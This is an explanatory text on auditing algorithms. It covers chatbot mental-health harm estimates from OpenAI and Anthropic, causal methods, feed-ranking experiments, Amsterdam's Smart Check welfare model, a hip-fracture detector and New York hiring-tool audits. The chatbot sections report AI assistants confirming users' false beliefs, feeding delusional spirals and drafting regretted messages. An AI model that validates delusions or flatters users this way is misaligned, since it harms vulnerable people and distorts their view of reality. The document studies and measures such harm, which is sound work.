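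Even with good weights, the correction assumes that the detector performs as well on the full set as on the checked cases. The study of scientific reviews used 164 checked pairs of comments to correct results for 65,704, and it lists this assumption as a limitation. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that when the assumption fails, errors in calibration distort the estimate more as sensitivity + specificity − 1 shrinks. Overstating the specificity by one point raises the estimate by about 1.3 points when this value is 0.8, and by about five when it is 0.2. If an auditor applies the same correction to two chatbots but the detector is more accurate on one chatbot's style, the results can also show a difference that does not exist.

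### What OpenAI counted

All these problems arise in measurements of harm from chatbots, where the events are rare and no person could read all the conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT:

| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

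The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the user percentages into numbers of people. With roughly 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Adding the three groups together would count some users more than once, because they show more than one kind of sign. The user and message columns have different denominators, and for suicide they also count different signs. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

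OpenAI describes the figures as initial estimates that may change materially, and says that finding enough real cases requires tolerating some false alarms. It did not publish the detector's sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders cannot check the correction or make their own. If 0.07% were the share of users the detector marked, a detector with 99.93% specificity could produce that figure from false alarms alone.

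OpenAI also reported that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced undesirable responses in these areas by 65% to 80%. This figure measures how well the chatbot followed OpenAI's own guidelines, and the clinicians who judged responses for the company agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases. OpenAI did not report what happened to the users. A person who writes about suicide may have been ill long before using ChatGPT, and may leave the conversation better or worse. The figures also omit anyone who was harmed but never mentioned it.

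### What Anthropic counted

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to measuring an effect of the chatbot itself. They analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment", which they define as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that are not really one's own, or acting against one's values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's true values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these effects. For example, a chatbot that confirms a user's belief in a government plot creates severe potential for a distorted view of reality.

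One language model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A stronger model then rated the potential for each kind of effect, such as distorted beliefs, as none, mild, moderate or severe in each remaining conversation. It used the same scale for conditions that might increase the risk, such as the user's vulnerability. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of all conversations. The researchers calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would fall into this category. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

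The overall rate depends heavily on what people use Claude for. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the total. If programmers moved to another product, the overall rate would rise even if no conversation became more harmful.

With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error is very small, so the main uncertainty is whether the model's ratings are right. Sharma and colleagues compared them with one person's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales. The model gave exactly the same rating in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%. On a four-level scale, however, a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe", so the second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. The sample,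 which deliberately included many severe cases, is also too small to estimate specificity precisely enough for rates below one in a thousand. In a separate test, the initial filter wrongly removed about 12% of the relevant conversations. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, sometimes with consequences such as ending a relationship or losing money. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways they regretted, such as sending a message Claude had drafted. The researchers consider these rates a probable lower bound, because people who regret something may never return to tell the chatbot, and people who still believe a falsehood won't regret acting on it. This is a sound argument about missed cases, but the rates are a lower bound only if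 the two classifiers also raise few false alarms, and the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to test them on.

User ratings would not have revealed most of this, and an auditor who used them to measure harm would have drawn the wrong conclusion. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of approving ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

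The study also misses some effects. The first filter excluded users with malicious intent, so the study does not count harm they might do to others with Claude's help. The researchers examined each conversation separately, and could not see whether the same person returned every day or what that person did afterwards.

### Looking beyond a single conversation

Later studies follow fewer people in more detail. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the logs of 19 users whose conversations had fed delusions. The logs contain about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations. Nine users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about travelling faster than light, and nine had discussed whether the AI was sentient. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82 because a few very long conversations contained much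 of the material. A random sample of conversations would mostly contain short ones. Researchers can use logs like these to trace how a delusion grows over months, but they can't estimate how often this happens from 19 people who were selected because something had gone wrong.

*DelusionEval* (2026) uses similar material to test how current chatbots would continue 677 conversation histories, built from the real conversations of 18 users who reported such experiences. The chatbots still showed behaviour associated with delusional spirals. The test measures how a model responds in a dangerous situation, not how often the situation occurs or what the next user would do.

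Researchers need evidence other than chatbot conversations to find harm that happens outside them. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reviewed patients' records at an American academic medical centre for psychotic episodes that involved a chatbot. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the review linked chatbots to worsening symptoms in a small fraction of patients, and that 61% of the cases were people in their first episode of psychosis.

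That percentage is a share of the cases, so it does not give the risk to a first-episode patient. It shows that such patients are more vulnerable only if they make up less than 61% of the comparable patients whose records the researchers searched.

Medical records also miss people. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* describes an earlier study in which the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues examined hospital notes. They could find only the patients who had happened to mention a chatbot, because doctors did not routinely ask. Østergaard called these cases "the tip of the iceberg". The researchers also could not prove from the notes that a chatbot had made anyone worse, since some patients might have deteriorated without it.

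## How can an auditor show that the algorithm caused an effect?

In the benefits office, 44 of the 873 people the office wrongly flagged fell behind on their rent, but some of them might have fallen behind anyway. Suppose the auditor also follows up the 8,827 unflagged applicants without errors and finds that 88 of them fell behind. The rate is 5% among those wrongly flagged and 1% among the others, so a flag seems to raise the risk by four percentage points.

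That conclusion would be premature, because the two groups differed before the office scored them. The model flags people with missing documents and recent moves, who may already have been short of money. The effect of a flag also depends on how staff respond. If one branch stops every flagged payment and another phones the applicant first, the same flag can lead to arrears at one branch but not at the other.

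On social media, it is also hard to separate an algorithm's effects from those of users' own choices. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that the median American user received 50.4% of their Facebook content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. Users choose their friends and the pages they follow, so this does not show that Facebook's algorithm kept people apart.

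### Compared with what?

The auditor needs to know what would have happened to the same people if they had not been flagged. If Y₁ is the share of the 873 flagged people who fell behind, and Y₀ is the share who would have fallen behind without a flag, the effect of the flags is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe Y₀, because the office flagged all 873, so the auditor has to estimate it from other people. If Y₀ is 3%, or about 26 people, the flags caused about 18 of the 44 cases and raised the risk by two points, not four.

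The auditor also has to decide which alternative to compare with the present model. In total, 132 applicants without errors fell behind on rent under the present model. The table gives invented totals for three alternatives.

| Alternative | Applicants in arrears | Extra cases under the present model |
|---|---|---|
| The office investigates nobody | 114 | 18 |
| Caseworkers choose whom to investigate | 125 | 7 |
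| A model trained on confirmed overpayments chooses | 119 | 13 |

A politician considering whether to investigate applicants at all needs the figure of 18. Managers considering replacing the model with caseworkers need the 7, and developers considering a new label need the 13. The model's supplier could truthfully advertise the smallest figure, saying that the model causes only seven more cases than caseworkers do, so a report should always name the alternative with which the model was compared.

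### From paired applicants to algorithms

Researchers who study discrimination faced the same problem. A landlord who turns away more Black applicants than White ones can reply that the Black applicants had lower incomes. Audit studies, which began with housing in the 1970s, deal with this by comparing applicants who are alike in everything but race.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) describe two versions of the audit in *Auditing Algorithms*. In a correspondence test, researchers send out matched job applications and randomly choose whether each employer receives one from "Emily" or "Lakisha". The two groups of employers are alike on average, so a gap in replies must come from the name. In an in-person audit, trained testers apply for the job or flat in person. This captures face-to-face discrimination, but two people always differ in more than race, and testers who expect unfair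 treatment may subtly provoke it. In both versions, researchers waste the time of employers or landlords without asking for their consent. Researchers have accepted this because the evidence is so important.

An auditor can test software the same way. Course slides from Penn HCI cite a 2013 study by Sweeney, in which Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for White-sounding ones. The early housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, but an audit of software such as a search engine usually targets one company, which may have the money and motive to resist.

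In the benefits office, an auditor could use a pair of invented applications to show that a change of address caused a flag, but not to measure how flags affect people's rent payments, because the applicants aren't real.

### Observing a platform from outside

Sandvig and colleagues adapted the audit study into five designs for internet platforms. One is the code audit. The publication of X's code, discussed earlier, showed the limits of this design. Sandvig and colleagues add that when the discussion site Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers publicly disagreed about what it did. In the other four designs, the auditor observes outputs.

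In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask people what they saw on a platform, or get them to share their searches and the results. This can show what different kinds of real users receive, but it is hard to tell why their results differ, because people with different incomes also search for different things. People may also misremember what they did, and Sandvig and colleagues cite surveys in which up to half of the answers did not match measured behaviour. Recruitment is difficult in practice because the sample has to include enough people from every relevant group, and many of them will not want to share searches about their health or debts.

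In a scraping audit, a program sends a platform many requests and records the replies. A journalist at *The Atlantic* found 76,897 film categories on Netflix this way. The method is good for describing what a platform displays in response to a request. But a program that fetches thousands of pages does not behave like a customer, so its results may differ from what customers see. Without random assignment, the auditor also cannot tell what caused a pattern.

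Sock puppets are false accounts run by a program. An auditor can create hundreds that differ in one respect, such as age, and show that this difference changes what the platform recommends. This design is the closest of the four to a correspondence test, and it suits subjects that real users are reluctant to discuss. However, Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025) note in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* that programmed accounts imitate people imperfectly, especially beyond the first few interactions. Platforms may block them or demand a telephone number for each one, which gets expensive. Enough false accounts might also alter the recommendations the auditor is trying to measure.

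Scraping and sock puppets also carried a legal risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers, and one of the four researchers behind *Auditing Algorithms* received legal advice that scraping almost certainly violated it. Harpenau and colleagues report that some rulings have since favoured auditors who broke a platform's terms of service, but still consider the law uncertain.

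Sandvig and colleagues therefore preferred the crowdsourced audit, in which paid or volunteer testers replace the programs. They found it absurd that a researcher could apparently pay a person to do something that would be unlawful if a program did it. If the testers follow a script, the auditor can vary one thing at a time. If they use their own accounts as usual, as in many later audits, unrecorded differences between them can again explain the results. Testers also cost money. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) points out that such audits had worked only on desktop computers, so they could miss what people see on their phones.

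### Changing a live system at random

These designs mostly record what a platform displays, not how it affects the people who see it. To measure that effect, the auditor can ask the organisation to change its live system for some people chosen at random.

The benefits office could toss a coin for each flagged application, investigating half as usual and letting the other half through. Because the split is random, the two halves will on average be alike in missing documents, savings, and anything else that nobody recorded. The uninvestigated half then provides an estimate of Y₀.

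The auditor should compare the two groups as the coin flip assigned them, even if caseworkers investigate some people they were supposed to let through. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat comparison. Moving those people to the other group would bias the results, since the caseworkers presumably had reasons for picking them. The comparison usually understates the effect of the investigation itself, because some people did not get what the coin assigned.

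The main difficulty is the number of people the trial needs. To detect a difference between 5% and 3% in arrears, the auditor would need about 1,500 people without errors in each half, by the same formula as for the two groups of applicants. The office wrongly flags 873 people a year, so the trial would take nearly three and a half years. Measuring a more common effect, such as late payment, would be faster. The office must also accept that some applications with errors will go through, though it may learn something useful from them.

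### Just above and just below a threshold

If an office refuses to assign flags at random, an auditor may still be able to measure their effect by comparing applicants just above and just below the threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose the office buys a model that produces continuous probabilities between 0 and 1, and it flags applicants above 0.5. An applicant at 0.501 gets a flag and one at 0.499 does not, although they hardly differ. If 9% of the people just above 0.5 fall behind on rent, compared with 4% of those just below, the flag raises the risk by five percentage points for people near the threshold.

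The auditor can also allow for staff who don't always follow the flag. Suppose they stop payments for 80% of the people just above the line and, for other reasons, 10% of those just below. Crossing the line then decides whether payments stop for 70% of people, so stopping a payment raises the risk by 5 / 0.7, or about seven points, for those whose payment depended on the flag. This assumes that a flag does no harm unless the payment stops.

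The comparison is only fair if nothing else changes at 0.5 and nobody can control which side of it a file falls on. If caseworkers re-enter files to push favoured applicants below the line, the two groups will differ in more than the flag. An unusually high number of files at 0.49 would be a warning sign. The result does not apply to someone with a probability of 0.95, who may have very different finances.

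The office's present formula is poorly suited to this method because it produces so few different scores. No application can score between −0.1 and 0.2, and applications on either side of that gap differ in real ways, such as whether the applicant has a previous claim.

### Experiments on social media feeds

Researchers have learned most about political feeds from randomised changes. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on several experiments around the 2020 US election. Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say on the analysis.

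In the experiment reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. Nyhan and colleagues kept the algorithm but moved down all content from sources that shared the user's political leaning. This content made up 36.2% of these users' feeds, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Content from politically mixed sources mostly took its place, and content from the other side increased only modestly.

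Researchers can also reorder a feed without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, asked X users to install a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to the researchers' server. There, a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. For some participants, the researchers moved posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes down the feed. In a parallel experiment, they added such posts to other participants' feeds. Control groups used the same extension, with the same delay of about three seconds, but kept X's order. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

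X let users choose between its algorithm and a chronological feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people in the summer of 2023 to use one or the other, chosen at random. Some participants therefore switched the algorithm on, while others switched it off. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used a browser extension to test five new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 election. One promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and another added news from reliable sources of varied political leanings.

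The table gives the main results. Affective polarization is dislike of people who support the other party. A standard deviation (SD) measures how much people's answers normally vary.

| Study | People and duration | Change | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users, 3 months | Algorithm off | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users, 3 months | A third less content from like-minded sources | None detected on eight measures |
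| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 X users, 7 days | Hostile posts moved down | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale of 100 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 529 X users, 7 days | Hostile posts added | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 1,206 X users, 7 weeks | Algorithm on | Views on policy and news 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 3,759 X users, 7 weeks | Algorithm off | No significant change |
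| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of three platforms, up to 6 months | Five new rankings, averaged | Affective polarization 0.027 SD lower |

The size of the effects that Piccardi and colleagues found is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer feelings runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. The result that Stray and colleagues found is also less secure than readers might expect from a study of that size. It was significant at the 5% level, but they tested ten main outcomes. If the rankings had affected none of them, and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. However, the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, which supports the finding.

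### Why did the studies reach different conclusions?

The results disagree less than they seem to. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more, so the Facebook experiment could have missed an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found. If answers on the 100-degree scale have an SD of 20 degrees, the 2.1-degree effect on X would be about 0.11 SD, also just below that limit.

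The studies also changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts and cut exposure to them by 91%. Nyhan and colleagues moved down all posts from like-minded friends and pages, including holiday photographs. Political content made up only 6.9% of the median Facebook user's feed, while politics and social issues made up 32% of what participants in the X experiment viewed, partly because the researchers had excluded people who saw hardly any such content. A change to political posts therefore affects a larger share of the X participants' feeds.

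Switching an algorithm on may also have a different effect from switching it off. Gauthier and colleagues found that participants who turned it on became more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% followed at least one, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed with the chronological feed). Posts from these accounts would still appear after a user turned the algorithm off. This could explain why Guess and colleagues saw no change in attitudes when they removed algorithms that people were already using.

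This explanation is plausible, but the study randomly assigned only the new feed, not the one each person started with. The people who switched the algorithm on came from the 24% of participants who had previously chosen to avoid it. They were older and more likely to have a college education than the rest. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for recorded differences like these, but the researchers acknowledge that unrecorded ones, such as a desire for control, might account for it.

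Finally, an algorithm can affect one outcome and not another. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in what people thought about the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, but no change in affective polarization, or hostility towards political opponents.

None of these experiments shows what would happen if a platform changed the feed for everyone. Politicians and journalists might then write different posts to suit the new ranking. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefit, but their experiment could not test it because people were still writing posts to suit the old algorithms.

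### Does a measured effect show what to repair?

An impact audit can reveal an effect without explaining it, as Amazon's prices showed. Mittelstadt objected that such an audit may not help anyone improve the system either. He also argued that nobody can call a feed biased without knowing something about the content it left out.

Gauthier and colleagues collected some of the necessary information about the alternatives from participants who ran a browser extension, which saved the first 100 posts from both the chronological and algorithmic versions of their feed. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological version but 11.3% in the algorithmic one. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological version and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. These differences show what the algorithm promoted relative to a chronological feed.

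User audits and scraping can reveal a pattern without its cause. Paired tests can show which input made the difference, but not always why. Sweeney's comparison suggests that the name affected which ads appeared, but an outside auditor can't tell whether the advertiser picked those names or Google's software had learned from users' clicks, and each would need a different fix. The benefits office has an easier task, because if changing only the address triggers a flag, the developers know which weight to examine.

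Turning a whole algorithm on or off also doesn't show which part is at fault. From the main result of Gauthier and colleagues, X could not tell whether to change how it chooses posts, how it treats news organisations or something else. Simply switching the algorithm off may not undo the effect, since doing so in their study did not move opinions back.

The feed-reordering experiments answer Mittelstadt better, because the researchers changed one component and measured the result. Piccardi and colleagues identified a kind of post that X could move down. They did not find out why X's algorithm had ranked those posts where it did, but X could move them without knowing why. Stray and colleagues came close to isolating a component in the same way. Promoting constructive posts alone did not significantly reduce polarization, while promoting them and also moving insulting or outraged posts down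 reduced it by 0.042 SD. But the effects of the two rankings did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not prove that moving the hostile posts down made the difference.

The benefits office could use the same approach to find out which part of its process causes people to fall behind on their rent. It could keep paying a random half of the flagged applicants while staff investigate. If they fall behind less often than the other half, the office can end automatic suspensions, even if no one has explained the model's weights.

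## What has happened when systems were audited?

Amsterdam built a system called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. It was much like the model in the invented benefits office, and the city checked it at almost every stage. Outsiders know an unusual amount about it because the city gave journalists its documents, its code and several versions of the model, and ran tests for them on records it could not legally share.

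### Smart Check's purpose and data

Amsterdam's caseworkers read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit homes unannounced. An investigation can delay payments. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that, according to a city adviser, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share of them finding errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

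The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, whose score is a sum of curves that people can read. It used 15 features, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that its staff's labels were open to subjective interpretation, so the model could learn their prejudices. The investigated cases also differed from ordinary applicants. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods, notes that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of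 people.

As a rough calculation, suppose that half of the training cases and 7% of real applicants deserved investigation, and that the two sets were otherwise alike. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 7 / 93 gives the odds among real applicants, about 0.096 to 1. The model could therefore flag people with only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. Reading the curves would not reveal this error, because it comes from the mix of training cases.

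The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, objected to the project itself. The city presented its plan to the council in autumn 2021. Members' criticism led the developers to use fewer features and to drop age, but the council stopped cooperating after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It added that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was "disproportionate". The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project.

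The city and the council meant different things by proportionality. The city argued that a more accurate model would mean fewer unnecessary investigations, in its entry in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms (Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*). The council asked whether the city could justify scoring everybody to find so few offenders. The city had a partial reply, since it was looking for mistakes as well as fraud. But no accuracy test could settle the council's question, because even a perfect model would have to process the data of 97 honest applicants for every three dishonest ones.

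### Which measure of fairness did the city choose?

Amsterdam decided to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. This differs from the false positive rate, which is the share wrongly flagged among only the people who did not deserve investigation. Lighthouse Reports calculated both, and two other measures, for the original model.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
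|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |

Dutch applicants fared worse when measured by the share of flags that were wrong. But non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged 1.3 times as often as Dutch applicants on the city's measure, and their false positive rate was 1.7 times as high. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants counted as deserving investigation, so a smaller share of the non-Dutch group could be wrongly flagged.

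The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups, and thought that the share of flags that were wrong mainly described the model's efficiency. This choice was defensible, and the city made it openly. But if the city had brought both groups to 14% on its own measure, and the proportion of each group deserving investigation had stayed the same, the false positive rates would still have been about 35% and 26%. A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would have had good reason to prefer that the city equalize false positive rates instead.

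### The first test and the repair

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as people of Western nationality, and men 14% more often than women. Leaving nationality out of the features had not prevented the disparity between nationalities, because other features can be correlated with nationality.

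The city also measured its caseworkers' bias in the same way, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. Overall, the model was more biased than the caseworkers.

To repair the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that deserved investigation, they gave more weight to applicants of Western nationality and less to those of non-Western nationality, and they did the reverse among cases that did not. This weakened the link in the training data between deserving investigation and features associated with non-Western nationality. The gap almost vanished in a new test, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

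The team had not tried to correct the bias against men, and it remained. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between groups in the share of wrong flags had widened, as is mathematically expected when groups differ in how many people deserve investigation. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they were now at a greater disadvantage. The city had never tested for bias related to parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the correction might also leave smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, exposed to bias that would be hard to detect.

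### The live pilot

Smart Check then screened nearly 1,600 real applications over about three months in 2023. (The city's register gives the dates as April to July, Lighthouse Reports as June to August.) The city had built it to flag fewer people than the caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and it was hardly better than they were at finding applications that deserved investigation. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

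Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low for ordinary applicants, which the city could have raised. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though it may partly be chance. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of men and 18.3% of women, which is 22% more, an auditor would need about 2,000 people of each sex to detect the gap reliably, by the formula used earlier for the benefits office. That is more people than the whole pilot included. The tests also relied on city staff's judgements of which flags were wrong, which could be biased too.

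The project manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination and wanted about 12 more months of testing. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with such bias. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

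| Check | What it caught | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation with the Participation Council | Unsuitable features, and doubt about the project's purpose | How the model would perform |
| Review of the features | Obvious demographic data and substitutes for it | Whether the remaining features would still produce bias |
| Test on past applications | Bias against men and people of non-Western nationality | Whether a repair would work on new applicants |
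| Same test on caseworkers | A different bias in the existing process | How to correct the caseworkers |
| Retest after reweighting | That the targeted gap had closed | Gaps for groups nobody tested |
| Live pilot | Too many flags, little gain in accuracy, new gaps | Why the bias had reversed |
| Journalists' analysis | Bias against parents, worsened by the repair | Whether the city's totals were correct |

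The last limit exists because the journalists saw only totals for each group. They found no sign of manipulation, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected, went back to judging the applications. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center. The city's register entry for the algorithm, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use but still includes the pre-pilot claims that it treated groups more equally and judged applications better than staff did.

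### A hip fracture detector

Smart Check was no better than the people it would have replaced. Researchers in Adelaide examined a neural network that detects hip fractures in X-rays and found that a medical system can outperform specialists and still be unsafe.

They used the procedure in *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), which is adapted from SMACTR, the pre-release audit described earlier. A correct answer counts as an error if the system reached it for a bad reason, such as diagnosing skin cancer from a surgeon's pen marks. When errors recur under the same conditions, the auditor records a failure mode. The procedure gives separate tasks to developers, who can change the system, and to hospitals, which usually can only change how they use it. Liu and colleagues recommend ranking possible failures by risk, mainly as an aid to thinking, and do not expect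 the ranking to show whether a system is acceptable.

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, compared a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays with five radiologists, using 200 fractured and 200 unfractured hips. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen fractured hip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfractured one. The network's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. On X-rays from Stanford, in the United States, the network still achieved 0.980.

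An AUC measures only how well a system ranks cases, so it can hide a badly placed threshold. Suppose that at one hospital fractures score between 0.6 and 0.9, healthy hips score between 0.1 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. If different X-ray equipment at another hospital lowers every score by 0.2, every fracture still outranks every healthy hip, so the AUC stays perfect, but the system misses the fractures that now score below 0.5. Something similar happened at Stanford, where the network detected a smaller share of fractures at the threshold chosen in advance, according to *The Lancet Digital Health*'s editorial *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022).

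The auditors then divided the 400 hips by type of patient and type of fracture, and a radiologist examined every case the network had got wrong. The network made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those deformed by Paget's disease. One fracture it missed was so badly displaced that a lay person would have seen something was wrong. Radiologists mostly miss subtle fractures, so a hospital relying on its experience of human mistakes would not have expected this error.

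These findings suggest that a hospital could set the threshold on its own X-rays before using the system, and have a doctor check patients with bone disease particularly carefully. It should not use these results for patients with metal implants, because the researchers excluded such patients. The evidence on other hospitals is limited, since the Stanford test covered only 81 hips. The researchers also did not test whether the subgroup differences were statistically significant. They had developed the network themselves, and an outside auditor might have looked for other faults, although developers who publish their own system's failures deserve some trust.

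### Nine algorithms in Dutch government

Most public bodies publish far less about their systems than Amsterdam did, but a national auditor can demand access. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the central government's spending and management, examined nine government algorithms in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It assessed each against basic requirements for governance, data and model, privacy, and computer security.

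Three of the nine met all the requirements. The other six had problems that ranged from weak control over performance to possible bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The police, for example, did not check for bias in a system that predicts where crime is likely. The Court's method is good at finding missing safeguards, but it does not measure how many people an algorithm has harmed, and an organisation can lack a safeguard without having hurt anyone.

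Nine algorithms are also too few to represent a whole government. In 2024 the Court asked central government organisations which AI systems they had, and counted 433 at 70 organisations. Only about 5% of these systems appeared in the public register, so an auditor who chose cases from it would have missed nearly all of them. More than half of the systems had no risk assessment.

### New York's compulsory bias audits

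Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has forbidden employers to use certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless they have paid for an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates impact ratios from the share of candidates the tool selected in each sex, each ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool only scores candidates, the auditor instead uses the share who scored above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

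Comparing how many people in each group score above the median can hide a disparity. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores whose averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85, which is above the usual warning threshold of 0.8. But if the employer interviews only the top 5% of all candidates, it interviews about 6% of one group and 4% of the other, and the ratio falls to about 0.66.

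In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for the published audits as job seekers might. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges this for itself, and two companies could use identical software but only one need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report or notice breaks the law.

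Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day, but a low impact ratio could help rejected candidates win a much larger sum in court. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Either selective publication or fair tools could explain this, and the published reports alone cannot show which.

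For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because an audit is counted in the 53% even if only one of a dozen ratios is low. The later study also included many more audits.

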